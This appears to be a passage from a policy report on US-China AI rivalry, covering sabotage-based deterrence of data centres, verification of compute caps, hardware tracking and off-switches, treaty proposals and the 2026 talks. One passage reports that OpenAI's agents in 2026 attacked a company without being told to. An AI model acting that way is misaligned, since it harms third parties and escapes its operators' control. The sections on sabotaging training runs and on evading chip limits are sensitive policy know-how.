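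A government would begin with spying and then move to secret cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally bomb them. To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other which acts would trigger which steps. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to show that a site is used for ordinary work. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would notice it and have strong reason to disrupt it.

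Large data centres are easy targets. They cannot be moved, and they draw hundreds of megawatts, which requires power lines, substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. Training is also fragile because thousands of chips must exchange results at every step, so one failed part can halt the run. An intruder who introduced small errors might ruin weeks of work before engineers noticed.

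The United States concentrates more of its AI computing power at very large sites than China does, so a rival could badly hurt American developers by disabling a few buildings. Chinese developers would be harder to stop, though they also have fewer places where they could train the largest models.

The leader's caution does not remove the motive for sabotage. In the Armstrong model, a follower with enmity of 1 gets nothing from the leader's success. If such a follower could sabotage the leader, it would want to, even if the leader's project were perfectly safe. A lead could therefore reduce the danger of accidents but increase the danger of attack, unless the leader could convince the follower that it would share the benefits or respect the follower's security.

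Critics of MAIM doubt that governments could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that progress towards superintelligence is much harder to see than the proposal requires. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether it is running a chatbot or training a system to improve itself. Better algorithms may not require any new buildings that a satellite could detect. Spies inside the companies might know more, but they could be wrong or late. Once a finished model has been copied elsewhere, destroying the building where it was trained achieves little.

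The other main objection is the risk of escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubted that the proposal would be as stable as its proponents hope. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. A government might reasonably doubt that its rival would launch one, and continue its AI programme despite the threat. Cyberattacks are less dangerous, so the threat of one is more credible, but Rendall and colleagues point out that they might not stop an AI programme.

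Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country can retaliate after missiles have been launched, so it doesn't need to act on a guess. Sabotage works only before the rival succeeds, which gives a country reason to act early and on poor evidence. Secret sabotage deters a rival only if the rival realizes what happened, and it may not, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons.

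The accidents of 2026 make this worse. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. If a similar group broke into a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the United States had ordered it. It might not believe an American denial, even if the denial were true.

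## Whether the two countries could limit computing power and check each other

Instead of threatening to sabotage each other's data centres, the two governments could agree to limit them. Each would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are computing. Even a small error in the count could hide enough chips to train a large model. If China has the equivalent of 2.6 million H100s, missing 1 per cent would leave out 26,000 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four days. Missing 5 per cent would leave out enough to repeat Grok 4's run in under four months.

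In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no new research, and those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. These are the ratings for the main ones:

| Method | What it could do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trade data | Show how many chips cross borders | Currently deployable |
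| Chip registry | Show how many chips exist and who holds them | Near-term |
| Site inspection | Count the chips at a known site | Currently deployable |
| Power and heat observation | Find large sites | Currently deployable; near-term for telling AI from other work |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term; tamper-resistant versions require R&D |
| Signed reports from a secure part of the chip | Show which program ran | Requires R&D |
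| Operation counters on the chip | Show how much computing a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and expiring licences | Stop a chip that breaks the rules | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval by several governments | Block a training run until all have signed | Speculative |

According to these ratings, the methods that work today can count chips and find buildings, but methods that would reveal or control what the chips do are years away. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

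### Counting and finding the chips

In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world made advanced chips, those with features below 14 nanometres. An agreement could require these plants to give every chip a serial number and report its buyer. Later owners would have to report when they sell or scrap it. Satellite images and data on electricity use would help reveal undeclared plants. This registry would cover new chips well, but it wouldn't reveal chips that someone already holds. It would also depend on factories reporting honestly, and customs data can't expose false reports about chips that never cross a border.

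Inspectors could count the chips at a site and see how cables connect them. Ansari found no technical obstacle to regular inspections of data centres. Staffing looks manageable too, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes about 3,000 inspection visits a year to some 1,300 nuclear sites, and China's trial computing network monitors 1,129 facilities. However, inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about, and they see only what is there on the day they visit. Stricter inspections would involve arriving at short notice, monitoring sites continuously and destroying sample chips to look for tampering. Specialists do not consider the strictest inspections feasible yet.

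Power use can help inspectors find undeclared sites, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of a large cluster from above. But inspectors can't easily tell AI training from a climate simulation by power readings, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would raise false alarms. Power readings are also of little use for finding small clusters, because a thousand H100s need about 1.4 MW, no more than many ordinary factories.

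Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because even light in a vacuum would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy.

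Researchers cited by Ansari think that several dozen such servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. The method can show which region a chip is in, but not which building, and it fails if someone extracts the key or keeps the chip offline. It suits export controls, which require knowing whether a chip sold to Malaysia, for example, is still there. But under an agreement with China, many of the chips would be in China legally, and the United States would want to know how they were being used.

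### Seeing what the chips do

Software can already recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one test on data from a university supercomputer, it was right 95 per cent of the time across ten kinds of model, although nobody had tried to disguise the work. Even if users were honest, there would be many false alarms. If one in a hundred jobs were AI training and the software was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, about five out of six alerts would be false.

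More reliable checks would have to use the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 contains a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can sign a statement about the program it is running without revealing the data. An inspector could in principle use this statement to confirm that a developer had run a particular safety test. But the versions Ansari reviewed did not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, and a large training run uses thousands.

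A developer could also save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, with a record of the data used between them. An inspector would pick a short stretch of the training, repeat it on a cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the weights change the same way. This could catch a false account of a declared run, but it would not reveal an undeclared run. Existing versions of this method are also not provably secure.

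Some researchers propose adding new hardware. One design puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. This processor would monitor everything going in and out, count the operations, and erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. Another design spreads up to 10,000 small off-switches across the chip, each of which stops part of it unless it receives a fresh licence. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has manufactured either design and tested it against physical attack.

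A government with a good semiconductor laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip. Doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive, so Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is a bigger danger because it could affect every chip in a production run.

There is also little time to put such hardware in place. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so work begun now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Imposing the hardware is possible only while chipmaking is concentrated, which Ansari expects to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. All of these dates are guesses.

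### Two proposals

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. Further training of an existing model would have a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

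The main cap is low. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute, and GPT-4 about 21 times as much. These are the H100s and time needed to reach it, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40 per cent of peak:

10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

Reaching the cap would take about five years with 16 H100s, 29 days with 1,000, and three and a half hours with 200,000. The registration limit is consistent with the cap, because a cluster small enough to escape registration would take too long to matter. But 16 H100s fit into two servers, so the treaty would have to cover very many universities and companies.

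A higher cap would be much easier to check. The table shows the smallest cluster that could reach each cap in 100 days:

| Training cap (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI) | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |

Governments could probably enforce the last limit with existing satellites, power records and inspections. It is twice the compute estimated for Grok 4, so it would have allowed every training run with a published estimate as of September 2025. MIRI would object that models trained below that level may already be too dangerous. The choice of limit therefore depends on what inspectors can see and how close one thinks dangerous AI is.

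*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines three kinds of control. Chips would halt or slow down when they reached a limit or lost their licence. A worldwide registry would track chips and their buyers. Export rules and production quotas would limit how many chips reached the market. Most of the methods come from an earlier list by MIRI researchers, and one co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

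The proposal sets no limits of its own but mentions two figures that others have used as triggers for closer scrutiny: 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster has the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s and would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days, so the cluster limit alone would do little to enforce the training limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel that could update the limits quickly. The panel would lower the cap whenever a model reached a given level of ability with less compute than before.

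They argue that credible methods for a pause already exist, though they admit some of the hardware isn't ready. Ansari's ratings support the claim for registries and inspections but not for chips that enforce a limit themselves. This distinction matters most between rivals, because a country can use its police and courts against a company that ignores a cap, but neither the United States nor China could do that to the other.

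### What could defeat a limit

Chips already in use would be hard to count. Some were smuggled into China, and their owners would be admitting a crime by declaring them, so an agreement might need to offer an amnesty. If computing capacity kept growing as fast as it has since 2022, unregistered old chips would make up only a small share of the total after a few years. But if a treaty stopped this growth, the old chips would remain important.

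China makes some of its own chips, so records from Nvidia and Taiwanese factories would miss part of its supply. LineShine's builders have not disclosed who made its processors. To fill the gap, China would have to share the production records of Huawei and SMIC. Those records would show how many working chips each factory produces and which imported machines it relies on, the information American officials need to tighten export controls. Beijing is unlikely to share them while the controls remain.

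Better algorithms would weaken MIRI's cap just as they weaken the fixed thresholds in current laws. If algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP after three years to have the same effect. The 16 H100s would now take five years to reach the cap but could reach the lowered one in under three months, so the registration limit would have to fall as well.

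MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient. This ban would be harder to check than a cap, because a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips. But the cap would probably slow progress in efficiency, since much of that research needs large amounts of compute. The calculation for three years is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Training one model at several distant sites is also becoming easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of them, INTELLECT-1, was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6 per cent of MIRI's cap. Nobody knows whether the technique will work well for the largest models. If it does, inspectors could no longer concentrate on a few huge buildings.

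Military computers would also be hard to check, because neither government will want foreign inspectors near a machine that simulates nuclear warheads. But exempting them would leave a large gap in a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At its full mixed-precision benchmark speed, El Capitan could do that much computation in 17 hours, and LineShine could do it in about a day and a half. China's unlisted exascale machines might be as fast. The exemption would matter much less for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because El Capitan would need almost two years to reach it.

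### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Both proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some useful ways. They have civilian and military uses, they are expensive to make, inspectors can count them, and a few suppliers control the hardest steps in making them. Mauricio Baker argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty could be no harder than the checks governments have already managed for nuclear weapons.

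Nuclear inspectors have also worked on how to check secret objects. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure plutonium from a warhead inside a closed container. It showed only a red or green light, so that inspectors could check a declaration without learning the warhead's design. No treaty ever used it, but a similar device for classified computers might confirm, without revealing anything else a machine had done, that it had not trained a large AI model.

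AI chips would be harder to monitor than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that detectors at a border can find, whereas an AI chip looks like any other electronic part. A country would also need about a month to turn separated plutonium into a weapon, so the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within about that time. A hidden AI chip is ready to use at once, and 26,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap in little more than a day. Inspections would therefore usually discover such a violation too late to prevent it.

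Inspectors can watch a government dismantle a missile, but when it deletes a model, nobody can prove that no copy exists. These proposals rely on counting chips partly because a model's abilities are hard to measure, a difficulty that Rendall and colleagues stress.

China also has little experience of nuclear inspections with the United States. It was never a party to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. That treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year until Russia suspended them, and it expired in February 2026. But China accepts inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers ordinary chemical plants and lets a member demand an inspection at short notice. The convention is probably a closer model for data centres, which are also mostly civilian and privately run.

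Even with perfect inspections, the two countries would have to agree on how much computing power each may have. An equal cap on training would remove most of the United States' advantage in compute. A cap on total chips at today's levels would preserve the American lead, which China would find hard to accept. The naval treaty of 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Battleships were easy to count, but Japan resented its lower limit and left the treaty at the end of 1936.

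### Tracking chips and Beijing's objections

American interest in location checks has come from export control, not arms control. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Starting six months after the bill became law, advanced chips would need a way to verify their location before they could be exported. Exporters would also have to report signs that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. A bipartisan group of House members introduced a companion bill the same month. Bills from this Congress lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass them first.

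Nvidia has since developed optional software that lets a data-centre operator see where its chips are. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimates location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, much like the method described above. An operator who wants to hide diverted chips has no reason to switch it on. The November 2026 export rule relies on paperwork rather than on this kind of software.

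The Chinese government objects to such features. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor" security risks in the H20. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were already possible. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or "kill switch" and argued against adding one because hackers could use it too.

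A Chinese buyer has reason to suspect that an American chip with a location check also contains an off-switch. The check doesn't require one, but the buyer can't easily confirm what else the chip contains, and some American proposals do include remote shutdown. This suspicion would be weaker if both countries helped design the hardware and could inspect it. For this reason, one of the proposals Ansari describes recommends publishing the design of the security processor.

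Such a system would have to apply to both sides. China would want the same assurance about the chips in Abilene and Memphis, and the American government would have to allow its most important data centres to use hardware that Chinese engineers had helped approve. Ansari considers remote shutdown technically possible after more research but politically speculative, because few countries would let another switch off their computers.

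### The talks of 2026

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House published the commitment and an official Chinese summary echoed it.

Official talks resumed under Trump in 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports. But both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

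The American account, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the first of these the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It is to cover "risks and benefits", and the next exchange is due "by November 2026". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

The Chinese account is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, says the next exchange will be "in November 2026", and doesn't mention the new term. It also says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

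Neither government's passage on AI mentions computing power, chips, training runs or inspections. Neither defines an incident or specifies who would answer the call. Still, the channel could help if one country's AI agents break into the other's computers and nobody knows whether a person ordered it. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear weapons. But a hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

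In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help the two governments agree on what counts as a dangerous model, which they would need to do before capping computing power, though the tests themselves would not limit it.

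Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He said the agreement had nothing to do with the race, in which the United States had to stay ahead. Trump told reporters that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

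China's account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It does not say that the two leaders reached an agreement on military decisions. Xi may well have agreed in private, but the evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is weaker than the evidence for the narrower 2024 agreement, which both governments put in writing.

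It would also be very hard to verify. The same drone can attack with or without human approval, and a software update could switch it from one to the other. Inspecting chips or data centres would not reveal which way it was set. The word "major" leaves room for AI to make smaller decisions alone, and the US military is expanding in this area. Frudd reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

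Bessent also described a "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, according to *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026). If that led to real nuclear negotiations, the two countries would gain experience inspecting each other, which they could later apply to computers. The published accounts from Shenzhen mention chips only as a source of conflict, because China opposed the export rule issued three days earlier. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
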